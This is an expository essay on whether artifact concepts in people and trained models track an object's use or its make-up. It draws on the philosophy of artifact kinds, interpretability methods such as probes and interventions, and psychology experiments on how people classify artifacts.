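# Whether learned concepts encode what things are for or what they are made of

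## What it means to represent an object by its use or by its make-up

People sort made objects into kinds such as mops, keys and paperclips, and so do trained models, including language models and image classifiers. A concept here is whatever a person or model relies on to treat some things as paperclips and not others. It might depend on what the objects are for, or on their material and shape. Philosophers and psychologists have debated this question about human concepts for decades. It matters in practice for trained models because a system can have a goal that mentions an object, and the goal then covers whatever the system's concept of that object picks out.

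An ordinary paperclip is steel wire bent into one and a half loops. Pushing a few sheets of paper between the loops twists the wire a little, and the wire's springiness and its friction against the paper hold the sheets together. Four objects show where the two kinds of concept differ.

| Object | A paperclip by use? | A paperclip by make-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Looped steel wire holding paper | Yes | Yes |
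| The same wire in a world without paper | No | Yes |
| Plastic clamp of another shape, holding paper | Yes | No |
| Teaspoon | No | No |

A functional representation groups objects by their use, while a material representation groups them by composition, form or both. The two agree on the wire holding paper and the teaspoon but differ on the idle wire and the plastic clamp. A model could therefore sort ordinary office supplies without error, and an observer still could not tell which representation it had.

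### Purpose, accident and context

An artifact is an object that someone made or modified on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks the standard definition into three conditions: someone produced the object intentionally, modified some material to do it, and had a purpose in mind. Wood shavings aren't artifacts because no one intends to produce them, a stick thrown for a dog isn't one because no one modified it, and a sheet of paper torn up for no reason isn't one because the tearing had no purpose. It is less clear whether washing a shell to use as a paperweight makes it an artifact, but paperclips clearly are artifacts.

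Members of a functional kind belong to it because of what they do or are for. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes one such view, taken from the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. On this view, objects designed for the same technical function belong to one kind, and two of them can count as the same artifact despite different materials if their function, working principle and configuration match. The steel wire and the plastic clamp would therefore share a kind, but they might still be different artifacts, since configuration includes some aspects of form. Whether "paperclip" names a functional kind at all is a question for theories of artifact kinds.

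An object's intended function is the use its maker had in mind, while an accidental function is a use somebody else finds for it. People use paperclips to eject the SIM trays of phones and to pick locks, and in occupied Norway patriots wore them on their lapels as a sign of resistance. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) allows for both intended and accidental functions, depending on the account one adopts. We usually judge intuitively what a thing is by its intended function. In an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, related in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every flatiron in the world now props open a door, but we would still not call them doorstops.

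"Grouped by use" can mean at least two things, grouping by original purpose or by present use, and the two give different results when a use disappears. Suppose a factory bent a wire to hold paper last week, and all paper vanished this morning. The wire has lost its use but kept its intended function, so a representation that tracks makers' purposes still classifies it as a paperclip. In a world that never had paper, nobody could have made the wire to hold any, so the same representation would not classify it as a paperclip.

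Affordances, the actions that an object's physical properties make possible for a user, complicate this distinction further. Springy looped wire affords gripping thin sheets, even when the only thin sheets left are leaves and cloth. A model that has learned which things can grip will accept the wire as an instance of the concept even when it is not in use, much as a model that has learned their shape will. Correct answers about what an object could do are therefore weak evidence that a model's concept is built on what the object is for.

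The idle wire lacks a functional context, meaning the users, practices and other objects needed to use an artifact. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, in an example also found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an octagonal piece of metal painted red with four white letters, which becomes a stop sign only among people with certain conventions and laws. For a paperclip, the context includes paper and people who want to keep sheets together. Nobody can find that context by inspecting the wire, which is one reason to expect systems trained on pictures to have trouble with it.

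A goal concept specifies what a system is trying to obtain, produce or preserve. The usual example is the concept of a paperclip in an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) distinguishes belief-like representations, which are supposed to fit the world, from desire-like ones, which the world is supposed to fit. Yetman's conditions for representation cover only the belief-like kind. A goal concept is desire-like, so how a model describes or classifies paperclips is indirect evidence about what it would pursue.

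### Composition and form

"What an object is made of" combines two properties that can vary separately. Composition is the material, such as steel, plastic or cloth, and form is the shape and arrangement of parts. The plastic clamp differs from the looped wire in both, so if a model doesn't classify the clamp as a paperclip, either difference could be the reason. Testing two more objects would separate these explanations. A binder clip, which is a folded strip of spring steel with wire handles, is close to a paperclip in composition but very different in form. A plastic clip moulded in the familiar looped outline has a paperclip's form but contains no steel. Both hold paper, so a representation that groups objects by that use includes both.

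Many experimenters vary only form or only composition, then report a result about "appearance" or "material". Image-recognition researchers use the terms shape, which is form, and texture, which is a visible but fallible sign of composition. Both belong to make-up. In the standard test, experimenters combine the shape of one category with the surface texture of another and record which category the viewer names. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people more often go by shape, while convolutional networks, an older design of image classifier, often go by texture. No version of the test changes what the object is for, so a network's preference for shape over texture is not evidence about use.

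Some experiments with children do test the role of use. *Are Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Initially Attuned to Object Function* describes sets of objects, each built around a novel object with an assigned use. One was a soap dish covered in silver sandpaper, used for cutting playdough. Children could match it with a cutter or with another soap dish, which was wrapped in a blue towel and used for mopping up water. The second dish has the same shape as the first but a different covering, so the choice is between shape and use, and surface material gives no reason to pick the shape match. A child who picked the second dish would show that shape outweighed use, but this would be little evidence about the role of composition.

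### Why ordinary examples do not separate the readings

An object's use usually goes with a particular form and composition, because an object can do its job only if it has the physical properties that the job requires. *From Multi-Modal Property Dataset to Robot-Centric Conceptual Knowledge About Household Objects* builds this dependence into its account of what robots should know. The brain-imaging study *Large-scale functional overlap between dorsal and ventral object-responsive networks* defines tools as objects whose physical form relates directly to their function, such as hammers. Manufacturers also copy designs that work, and the copies appear in photographs and text.

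A learner trained on such data often sees the wire holding paper but hardly ever sees it idle in a world without paper. If the training objects with the right use were exactly those with the right make-up, a rule based on use and a rule based on make-up would give identical answers on all the data, so they would have the same training error. Something else would have to tip the learner towards one rule, perhaps which property is easier to extract.

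Across everyday concepts, the overlap between use and make-up is far from perfect. In *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities*, Dilkina and Lambon Ralph (2013) compared 52 concepts, including animals, foods, vehicles and tools, using feature norms (lists of properties that people give for a concept) that earlier researchers had collected. They measured the distance between each pair of concepts, separately for perceptual and functional features. After they cleaned up one of the lists, the correlations between perceptual and functional distances ranged from 0.08 to 0.42, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 among the perceptual sets. A bicycle is close to a motorcycle both perceptually and functionally, but functionally it is also close to a horse and a camel.

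Those numbers somewhat overstate the separation. The two functional lists correlated with each other at only 0.33, partly because one set of researchers counted behaviours such as swimming and laying eggs as functional and the other did not. The gap is also smaller for the objects discussed here. A screwdriver, for example, is similar to a hammer in both appearance and use. Text and pictures contain some evidence that could distinguish the two readings, but they contain the least for familiar tools.

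Researchers who want to separate an object's use cleanly from its physical form have to design stimuli for that purpose. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* describes a picture set by Bracci and Op de Beeck with six categories of nine objects each, in which every object has a counterpart of matching shape in another category. This makes shape independent of category, but a category such as "minerals" is not defined by use. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* comes closer to isolating use. It compares tools, which people hold in order to act on other things, with objects that people can pick up but do not act with, such as a glass. The two groups are matched for perceived shape, orientation and real size, so a difference in response to them is hard to attribute to shape or size, though it might still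 reflect an affordance rather than an intended function.

### Information present, information used, membership decided

Three similar claims about a model need different evidence. The weakest is that the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, contain information about an object's use. A stronger claim is that some of the model's behaviour depends on that information. The third, which bears most directly on the paperclip cases, is that the information determines whether the model counts a new object as a member of a category.

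A model's activations can contain information about an object's use without representing the use itself. This information is usually measured as mutual information, I(*h*; *U*) = H(*U*) − H(*U* | *h*), where *h* is the activations, *U* is the use, and H is uncertainty. It is above zero whenever knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the use. Because form predicts use in ordinary data, even a model that encoded only form would meet this standard. A stricter measure holds form *F* and composition *C* fixed and tests whether I(*h*; *U* | *F*, *C*) > 0. If form and composition completely determine use in the data, this quantity is zero for any model, so the test needs objects, like the idle wire, whose use they do not determine.

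*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing systems that infer the intentions of drones, defines when a classifier depends on a property. A classifier *f* that receives observations *O* uses a property *M* if P(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₁)) differs from P(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₂)) for some pair of values. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the property instead of just observing it. The paper also proves that a property can be readable from a representation even when the classifier's output does not depend on it, because the output may depend wholly on another variable that changing *M* does not affect.

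Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the information readable from a trained network's activations can differ from the information that affects its answer. They trained an image model to count black squares and rectangles, then tested whether they could read the count from its activations and whether transplanting activations from one picture's run to another's changed the answer. In the final layers, they could read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90 percent accuracy, but transplanting those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read at that position, but transplants changed the model's answer from one object to two. Because the network was small and the task artificial, the study doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

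Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing works. A person who navigates by the map does nothing that concerns ink, so on Yetman's account the map does not represent it. Similarly, a model's paperclip activations could carry information about what paperclips are for without the model using that information.

Even when a language model's behaviour depends on what an object is used for, its judgements about membership may not. The model could draw on information about use to finish the sentence "People use paperclips to hold" but rely only on form when asked whether the plastic clamp is a paperclip. To find out what decides membership, an experimenter has to test both the idle wire, which changes the use but keeps the form and composition, and the clamp, which changes the form and composition but keeps the use. If the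 model's answer follows the use in both cases, then use decides membership.

Probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, give evidence about whether the information is present. Interventions, which alter activations and record which outputs change, give evidence about whether the model uses it. Classification tests with objects whose use and make-up conflict help show which of the two determines category membership, and experiments with agents whose target loses its use extend that question to goals. Negative results are harder to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a failed probe does not show that a property is missing. They also warn that deleting information without any loss of performance does not show that the model wasn't using it, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer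 by another route.

A related problem arises in research on shape and texture. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the cue that determines a network's answer when two cues conflict from the cue it relies on to recognize ordinary pictures. Researchers usually measure this reliance by degrading one cue and seeing how far accuracy falls. An earlier comparison of this kind had found that convolutional networks rely more on shape. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with distortion at levels that reduced the separability of the categories by similar amounts. All five networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, reversing the earlier conclusion. Researchers face the same problem if they remove information about use from a model, then information about form, and compare the damage.

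A concept can depend on both use and make-up. A model might need some minimum of both, or let a strong match on use compensate for a weak match on form. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects to the standard conflict test because it forces a choice between shape and texture and may hide reliance on anything else, such as colour. A paperclip test with two permitted answers would have the same problem. Graded judgements over many combinations of use, form and composition would show how much weight the model gives each.

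The weights may also shift with the task. The psychologists Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman found that how people classify artifacts varies with what they are trying to communicate, and that the maker's intention matters for some purposes and hardly at all for others. For models, the philosopher Harding ties the claim that a system represents a property to a particular task. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as owning a map explains trips between any two points in the city. For artifact concepts, Harding's narrower wording is safer to begin with, because an office worker sent to find a paperclip will bring back a plastic clamp if it is for holding a contract together, but not if it is for opening a jammed SIM tray.

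## Philosophical arguments about what makes something a chair or a can-opener

Philosophers who ask what makes an object a chair or a can-opener have usually started from its use. Function essentialism is the view that every artifact must have a function, and that this function determines its kind. On this view, can-openers are a functional kind, and the lever and cutting wheel matter only because they open cans. Other philosophers instead classify artifacts by the maker's intention, by a history of copying, or by a mixture of features that includes form and composition.

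### Function essentialism as an argument

The view draws on everyday practice. People make artifacts for a purpose, find other uses for them, and throw them away when they stop working. They also name many artifacts after a use: Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give "screwdriver", "computer" and "paperclip" as examples. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, reconstructs the view from remarks scattered through the literature. In outline, the reconstruction gives this argument:

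1. Every artifact belongs to some artifact kind, such as chair or can-opener.
2. Necessarily, each artifact kind K has a function F that all members of K have and nothing else has.
3. Therefore every artifact has a function.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith supported a cautious version in 1980, writing that "at least for the most part" two artifacts belong to one kind because they perform the same function. Lynne Rudder Baker dropped that qualification and held that members of a basic artifact kind necessarily have its intended function.

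Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, also holds that every object has a primary kind, which is what the object most fundamentally is, and that no object can lose its primary kind and still exist. If "can-opener" is a primary kind, and belonging to it entails having the function of opening cans, then a can-opener has that function for as long as it exists. Once people stop opening cans for good, either the can-opener still has its function or it has ceased to exist.

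Baker thinks an abandoned can-opener could cease to exist without any damage, because she distinguishes an artifact from the matter that constitutes it. Pieces of wood and steel come to constitute a hammer when they have the right shape and someone intends them for pounding. In her view, when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the shuttle ceased to exist but its particles did not. She contrasts this view with those of Peter van Inwagen, who denies that there are any artifacts, and David Lewis, for whom (as she reads him) a shuttle is just its particles. On both of their views, no object disappeared in 2003, and the only question about an abandoned can-opener would be whether the word "can-opener" still applies.

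Accounts of David Wiggins's view differ. Houkes and Vermaas list him with Kornblith as someone who treats functions as the essences of artifacts. Güngör (2023), in *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, reports that Wiggins denies that artifact kinds are real, because they lack determinate conditions for identity and persistence. Both descriptions could be right if Wiggins ties artifact words to functions without thinking that the words name real kinds. In that case, his view would not support Baker's claim about survival.

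### Broken and repurposed objects

A can-opener with a seized wheel cannot open cans, yet people call it a broken can-opener rather than a former one. Function essentialists can explain this if a function is what an object is supposed to do, whether or not it can. According to Baker, an object malfunctions when a competent operator tries to use it in conditions it was designed for and it fails to perform its intended function, provided that performing the function is physically possible. A car without fuel does not malfunction when it fails to start, nor does a computer when a two-year-old cannot operate it. By this definition, an intact can-opener in a world without cans isn't malfunctioning either, since nobody is trying to open anything with it.

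It is less clear when a broken can-opener stops being a can-opener. Baker describes a hammer with a rubber head that falls apart on stone. She says the hammer still exists and still has its intended function, though it may never perform that function again. She admits that no sharp line separates a broken hammer from something that is no longer a hammer, and accepts that reality itself is vague here. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that a car wrecked beyond repair is no longer a car, but Artiga says in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that a phone with a ruined motherboard has a function it will never be able to fulfil.

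The chair used as a doorstop is an easier case. Its intended function is still to be sat on, and Juvshik notes that a function essentialist can leave open whether it is also a doorstop.

The question is harder when everybody changes the use. Bloom's flatirons, which all prop open doors, still seem to be flatirons. Kornblith reached the opposite result for carabiners, the metal clips that climbers use to connect ropes. In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) develops Kornblith's example by supposing that the inventor wanted emergency brass knuckles and every later user wanted a connector. Kornblith thinks the users' purpose would then determine the kind. The cases differ because people made and used flatirons for ironing before turning them into doorstops, whereas nobody except the inventor ever wanted carabiners for fighting. Even so, a function essentialist has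 to say whose intentions count before the theory can classify repurposed objects.

### One kind with several uses, and one use with several kinds

A Swiss Army knife's many functions are no problem for the view, since premise 2 requires only that its kind have some function of its own. Aspirin is a harder case because people can use the same tablets occasionally in a high dose for pain, or daily in a low dose to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas conclude that a tablet is a painkiller in one context and a blood thinner in the other.

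Some objects seem to belong to a kind even though their makers did not intend them to do what the kind is for. Bloom imagines someone who builds a boat and intends that it never touch water. If it has the structure and materials of a boat, people would still call it a boat, and premise 2 is then false, because not every member of the kind has the function. Simon Evnine replies that this showboat has two functions. As a boat, it is for carrying people and goods over water. Because of its maker's plans, it is also for display, and this second function suppresses the first without removing it. Juvshik answers that if someone launched the boat, the maker could fairly rebuke them by saying that this is not what it is for.

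The rebuke does little to settle what kind of thing an object is. Evnine gives the example of a chocolate bar with a loved one's name on it, which is for eating, as chocolate bars are, and also for remembering the person. Its owner would rebuke anyone who ate it, but it would be strange to conclude that it was never food. In his reply, however, Evnine derives an object's function from its membership in a kind, so the function can no longer explain why the object belongs to that kind.

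Premise 2 also implies that no two kinds share a function, but many seem to. Chairs and stools both seat one person, and bicycles, tricycles and unicycles all carry one rider. Adding "with back support" to the function of chairs doesn't separate them from stools, because barstools can have backs and the folding curule chairs of ancient Rome had none. Crawford Elder, and separately Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes, avoid the problem by recognizing only very narrow kinds, such as the Eames 1957 desk chair. Elder accepts that "corkscrew" then doesn't name a kind, though "winged corkscrew" does. Juvshik objects that this gives up the everyday kinds that made the view attractive. These proposals also bring form into the definition, since they require an object to perform its function by means of a particular structure.

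A function essentialist could make the weaker claim that all members of a kind share a function, even if other things have it too. The showboat would still be a problem for this claim. Something besides function, most likely form, would also have to separate chairs from stools, so even the weaker claim makes "chair" a concept of both use and make-up.

The argument's conclusion, that every artifact has a function, also has counterexamples. Juvshik mentions doodles, sculptures bent out of paperclips, and a triangle cut from cardboard for no further purpose. Randall Dipert had argued that people act for reasons and that a maker's reason supplies the function. In Juvshik's counterexample, a man builds a chair to calm down after a fight with his boyfriend. Building the chair calms him, but the chair itself is for sitting, not for calming him. Baker avoids such cases by discussing only "technical"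 artifacts, which people make for practical ends. Juvshik objects that this reduces the thesis to saying that artifacts with functions have functions. His objection is fair for artifacts in general, but it does little to weaken the claim that can-openers are a functional kind, because nobody doubts that can-openers have a function.

### The maker's intention

Amie Thomasson's account groups artifacts by what their makers intended rather than by a shared function. In 2003 she proposed a condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an object belongs to an artifact kind K only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. The maker must have a substantive concept of what Ks are like, and this concept must largely match that of any earlier makers of Ks. The maker must also try to give the object the features that matter for being a K. Someone who pushes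 dirt into a heap and announces that it is a chair has not made one, because the intention must also largely succeed.

The features that matter may be functional, structural, historical or aesthetic. Thomasson points out that names such as "armchair", "tripod" and "fork" describe form. Other features concern how people should treat the object. For example, people throw away a paper towel after wiping up a spill but rinse and reuse a sponge. Thomasson can easily accept Bloom's showboat as a boat, since its builder meant to make a boat and gave it most of a boat's features.

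Paths and villages are harder to account for, because they can arise without anyone intending to make them. Thomasson restricts her account to kinds whose members all result from suitable intentions. Juvshik argues that an accidental creation becomes an artifact only when someone adopts it for a purpose. Güngör replies that archaeologists would not accept that a thousand-year-old path came into being on the day they recognized it as a path.

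Thomasson's account also provides a reply to Hilary Putnam, who claimed in 1975 that "pencil" refers in the same way as natural-kind terms such as "gold". On his theory of such terms, atomic structure determines what counts as gold, whatever speakers believe, and scientists have to discover that structure. Güngör reports that Putnam and Kornblith thought functions could determine what artifact words refer to in the same way. If "pencil" works like "gold", everyone could be wrong about what makes something a pencil.

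According to Thomasson, as Koslicki presents her view, the inventor of a new kind of artifact cannot be wrong in this way. The inventor decides what counts as a member of the kind, much as parents decide their child's name, whereas a chemist can be massively mistaken about a substance. Koslicki doubts that inventors have so much authority. Alexander Graham Bell may have intended the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing, but it would be strange to conclude that telephones are hearing aids. This example helps Putnam only a little, because the users set the standard instead of the inventor, and their standard is no more hidden than his was. Koslicki favours an account centred more on the object, because she thinks makers and users can both be poor guides to an artifact's kind.

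### Histories of copying

Ruth Millikan bases functions on history. What she calls an artifact's direct proper function is the effect that led people to reproduce earlier objects of its kind. Can-openers are for opening cans because earlier ones opened cans and people therefore made more. A newly invented type of can-opener has no such history, so Millikan adds derived proper functions, which come from the maker's intention to make something for a purpose. A prototype can therefore have the function of opening cans even if it never works.

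Elder also starts from copying but gives the maker a smaller role. The members of what he calls a copied kind share a distinctive shape or make-up, a function that explains why people went on copying them, and a historically proper placement. Floor lamps, for example, have a characteristic shape and give light from a suitable position among other furniture, and households copy them because they do this well. Elder argues that this history guides the artisan's work and depends little on the artisan's will. A copied kind is therefore defined partly by its form, not by its function alone. Elder acknowledges the drawback that neckties are not a copied kind on this account, because they don't appear to have a proper function.

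Some objects are widely copied although they never worked. Seventeenth-century doctors wore beaked masks against the plague because they believed bad air caused it, and people went on making the masks into the nineteenth century. The masks did not protect doctors, so protection cannot explain why they were copied. Millikan can still say that the masks have a derived function, because each maker intended them to protect. Artiga objects that allowing both sources of function gives ordinary objects too many functions. An umbrella would have the function of keeping off rain twice, once from its history and once from its maker's intention.

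Artiga's alternative treats intention and reproduction as two dimensions of a single property. An effect F of an object is a paradigm case of an artifact function if it meets both of these conditions:

- people have reproduced objects of that type partly because they did F;
- someone with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

Meeting either condition is enough for a marginal function. Hammers meet both. Amulets meet only the condition about intention, because they have never warded off the evil eye. Totem poles strengthen group identity, and communities have reproduced them partly for that reason, even if no one consciously intended the effect. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither condition and has no function. Under the requirement of control, a person on a sofa cannot give the Eiffel Tower the function of a giant bird's nest merely by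 deciding it has one.

Artiga's theory makes having a function a matter of degree, but it is a theory of functions, not of kinds. Artiga doubts that function alone determines an object's kind, partly because psychologists have found that physical features sometimes outweigh function when people categorize objects. He adds that even if it did, using a coin as a screwdriver would not make it one, because its function as money meets both conditions and so would count for more.

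### Clusters and several concepts

In *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, Juvshik favors a cluster view, in which an artifact kind depends on a group of features. The group often includes function but may also include form, composition, aesthetic properties, production method and place of origin. Champagne has to come from a particular region of France, and an Impressionist painting involves a particular style of brushwork. An A-frame cottage is a home, but its steep roof is more central to its kind than its use is. Because the importance of each feature varies from kind to kind, evidence that someone's concept of a can-opener depends on use would not show that their concept of a cottage does.

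A looser version treats no feature as necessary. Richard Boyd proposed that a biological species is a cluster of similarities that underlying mechanisms keep together, and Thomas Reydon has considered extending the idea to artifacts. A chair broken beyond repair could then still be a chair because it has enough of the other features. Reydon concedes that the view supplies no criteria for membership. Güngör adds that if freak natural events produced enough objects exactly like villages, a defender of this view would have no clear reason to insist that villages need a human origin.

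Güngör thinks the mistake is to look for a single concept, and distinguishes four that people already use:

- a morphological concept, which groups objects by similar form;
- a purely intentional concept, which covers whatever people made to be of a certain kind, with or without a function;
- an intentional-functional concept, which covers things that people made to perform a function;
- a residual concept, which covers by-products such as sawdust.

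Archaeologists sometimes sort finds by form alone, under headings such as "flat-bodied-with-protruding-legs". Among the !Kung of southern Africa, the shapes of arrowheads mark individual and social identity, so a researcher studying identity would classify differently shaped arrowheads separately even when they kill game equally well. Engineers more often group objects by intended function. All four concepts require some causal link to human culture.

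One objection is that Güngör has only recorded different uses of a word. He replies that sawdust and aeroplanes really do differ, since nobody intended to produce the sawdust. The reply is good, but it leaves a practical problem. When two of the concepts classify an object differently, we have to choose between them based on the purpose of the inquiry, and a person who wants "a chair" may not have a specific enough purpose to do that.

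### An intact can-opener after its users have gone

Suppose a working steel can-opener lies in a kitchen drawer after the last person has died. The metal is unchanged, but nobody uses can-openers, makes them or knows what they are for. The accounts differ on whether the can-opener still exists.

Houkes and Vermaas come closest to addressing the case of a can-opener in a drawer with nobody left to use it. They explain functions through use plans, which are series of actions that people carry out with objects to reach a goal, such as filling a percolator with water and coffee grounds to make coffee. Designers devise these plans and pass them on to users. On this account, an aeroplane taken out of service and put in an exhibition is a museum piece. Houkes and Vermaas tentatively suggest that an object stops being of its kind as soon as carrying out its use plan becomes impossible or generally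 irrational. With nobody left to carry out any plan, the object in the drawer would no longer be a can-opener. It would still be an artifact, since they count human-made objects as artifacts and rely on use plans only to sort them into kinds. Applying the principle to an undamaged object is an inference, because their own examples of loss are a wrecked car and toothpaste used to fill a crack in a wall.

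*Proper functionalism*, a thesis on how artifacts persist, leads to a stricter result. It holds that an artifact remains the same artifact as long as its form lasts and people maintain it according to their social practices. It compares these practices to the life that unifies an organism. Just as an animal's body can remain after the animal dies, the steel would remain after the can-opener ceased to exist.

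Baker's texts can be read either way on whether a can-opener would still exist after all people had died. She says that artifacts could not exist in a world without beings who have beliefs, desires and intentions, but a world whose people have all died once had such beings. She also holds that an object belongs to an artifact kind only in favourable circumstances. Koslicki, in *The Threat of Thinking Things into Existence*, explains that for tables these include established practices of using tables. If such practices have to continue, the can-opener ceases to exist when they end. If they only have to be in place when someone makes it, the can-opener survives. Baker's remark that a ruined hammer keeps a function it may never perform again favours survival.

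Accounts based on an object's history give a steadier answer, because the death of the users doesn't change who made the can-opener or what people had copied. On Millikan's account, an object keeps its function even when its environment prevents it from working, as a world without cans or people surely would. Elder's answer depends on what "historically proper placement" means. The can-opener qualifies if the phrase refers to the object's origin, but might not qualify in an emptied world if it refers to a suitable position among other household objects.

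Juvshik allows that some objects belong to their kind because a group accepts them as members, rather than because their maker intended them to be. For example, the figure-eight is a metal device made for descending a rope, and climbers later adopted it for securing a partner. If there were no more climbers, it might stop being a securing device but remain the descending device its maker intended.

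| Account | Is it still a can-opener? | Does it still have its function? | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith | No, if "perform" means present use; yes, if it means intended function | Same as for membership | Inferred |
| Baker | Probably; otherwise it no longer exists | Yes, while it exists | Inferred |
| Putnam | Depends on what nature can-openers share | Depends on the same thing | Inferred |
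| Thomasson | Yes | Yes, if the maker intended it | Inferred |
| Millikan | Yes | Yes | Function stated for unfavourable environments; the rest inferred |
| Elder | Yes, if placement means origin | Yes | Inferred |
| Artiga | Left open | Yes | Inferred from the broken phone |
| Juvshik | Yes, through the maker's intention | Usually, but membership does not require it | Inferred |
| Güngör | Yes by form or by the maker's intention | Yes, under the intentional-functional concept | Inferred |
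| Houkes and Vermaas | No, though it is still an artifact | No | Principle stated tentatively; this case inferred |
| *Proper functionalism* | No, it has ceased to exist | No | Condition stated; this case inferred |

The table omits Wiggins because the two descriptions of his view don't settle what he would say. Most of the other philosophers, including several who reject function essentialism, would still call the object a can-opener. Agreement that an object stays the same kind of thing after it loses its use is therefore weak evidence that its kind depends on what it is made of, because a function that comes from the object's past also survives that loss.

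Comparing the can-opener with an accidental duplicate distinguishes these possibilities better. Suppose an identical piece of steel formed by chance in a world that never had people. Baker, Thomasson, Millikan and Güngör would all deny that it is a can-opener, because nobody made it or copied it from anything. As with the wire in a world that never had paper, a concept based on origin would exclude the duplicate, while one based on make-up or affordance would include it.

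Philosophical argument can show which of these answers are coherent. Baker's account of primary kinds is inconsistent with saying that the can-opener still exists but has lost its function. Defining chairs and stools only as seats for one person is inconsistent with treating them as separate kinds. But people can coherently hold either that an abandoned can-opener is still a can-opener or that it isn't, so argument alone cannot show which view a particular person or model has learned to apply. Philosophers' intuitions are evidence about their own concepts and perhaps about those of other speakers, which psychologists have tested by experiment.

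## Experiments on how people classify and name artifacts

Psychologists test artifact concepts by describing an object whose use suggests one category and whose physical makeup suggests another, then asking people what it is. One hypothesis from the 1980s was that function is the core of an artifact concept, so that an object is a boat if and only if it has the function of a boat. Malt and Johnson tested both conditions in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (1989) and returned to the question in a 1992 article.

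### Usual function with odd features, and the reverse

Malt and Johnson first asked volunteers to explain what 17 everyday objects are for, in enough detail to distinguish each from similar objects. Other volunteers read these statements and named the objects that came to mind. After a similar check on descriptions of the objects' appearance, 12 categories remained.

In the first experiment, 40 people rated whether a described object belonged to a category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"). For example, the normal sweater was made of wool, with buttons down the front and sleeves ending in small openings. The odd one was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. In both descriptions, people wore the object over a shirt for extra warmth. Normal objects averaged 6.58 and odd ones 4.35. The odd objects scored above the midpoint of 4 in seven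 categories and below it in five, so in those five, having the right function was not enough for membership.

The second experiment kept the normal features and changed the function. Fifty-six people took part, and objects with their normal function averaged 6.54.

| Change to the function | Example: a thing with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides | Mean rating | Categories rated above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
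| Related | Holds criminals or exiles offshore | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Bizarre | Shelters and transports marine animals returning to the wild | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Normal function ruled out | Collects marine samples and never lets people aboard | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Many people will therefore call something a boat even if its makers never meant it to carry anyone, much as Bloom expected for his showboat. But 4.14 is barely above the point on the scale marked "can't decide", and function clearly mattered. Ruling it out lowered the average by 2.40 points, while the odd features in the first experiment lowered it by 2.23. We can't conclude from these similar drops that people give use and makeup equal weight, because nobody has measured whether a ban on passengers is as unusual for a boat as rubber is for a sweater.

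A defender of the hypothesis could say that the stated functions were too narrow. If boats are for carrying anything over water, the sampling vessel has the function of a boat. Malt and Johnson reply that a function this broad also covers rafts and life preservers. Chairs and stools pose the same difficulty for function essentialists.

Another explanation, which Paul Bloom proposed in 1996, is that people count something as a boat if they think someone intended to make a boat and succeeded, and that they treat its appearance as evidence of that intention. Kelemen and Carey, in *The Essence of Artifacts*, use this idea to respond to an example from Malt and Johnson's 1992 article. The object was a rubber sphere with a large suction cup and a team of dolphins to pull it. Participants refused to call it a boat, although its stated purpose was to carry passengers over water. Kelemen and Carey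 suggest that the participants didn't believe anyone would design a boat that way when better designs exist.

This may well be right about the dolphins. A similar reply could apply to the rubber sweater, since its description mentions only what people use it for, and a reader could suppose that somebody made it as something else. But if every effect of form can count as evidence about intention, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. A fairer test would give participants a convincing reason for the strange design and see whether they then accept the object.

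In 2003, Steven Sloman and Barbara Malt argued instead that people do not ascribe essences to artifacts or treat them as belonging to kinds. If they are right, the experiments measure how people choose a name for some purpose, and people have no further belief about what the object really is.

### The design stance in adults and children

Kelemen and Carey think that adults do have such a belief. They borrow the term "design stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and use it to mean explaining an artifact's existence, form, material and kind by the function its designer intended. For example, a coffee mug has a closed bottom and isn't made of ice because someone designed it to hold coffee. It can also hold pencils, but that use doesn't explain why it exists.

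Several experiments support this account of adults. Lance Rips found that people classified an object that had the features of an umbrella as a lampshade if its creator had intended it to be one. In other studies, adults called an object a teapot if someone had made it for tea, even though its owner used it to water flowers. They also said that a device made for exercising backs was still "for" exercising backs when people used it every day to stretch clothes. Adults denied, however, that a paper object shaped like a shower cap was a shower cap. The material changed their answer, probably because paper does not keep hair dry well.

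Adults don't always favor an object's original purpose. In a 2002 study by Tim German and Susan Johnson, most adults initially chose the designed function on half of the trials or fewer when asked what a novel object was "really for". Kelemen and Carey suspect a problem with the objects in that study, but the result at least shows that adults don't apply the design stance automatically.

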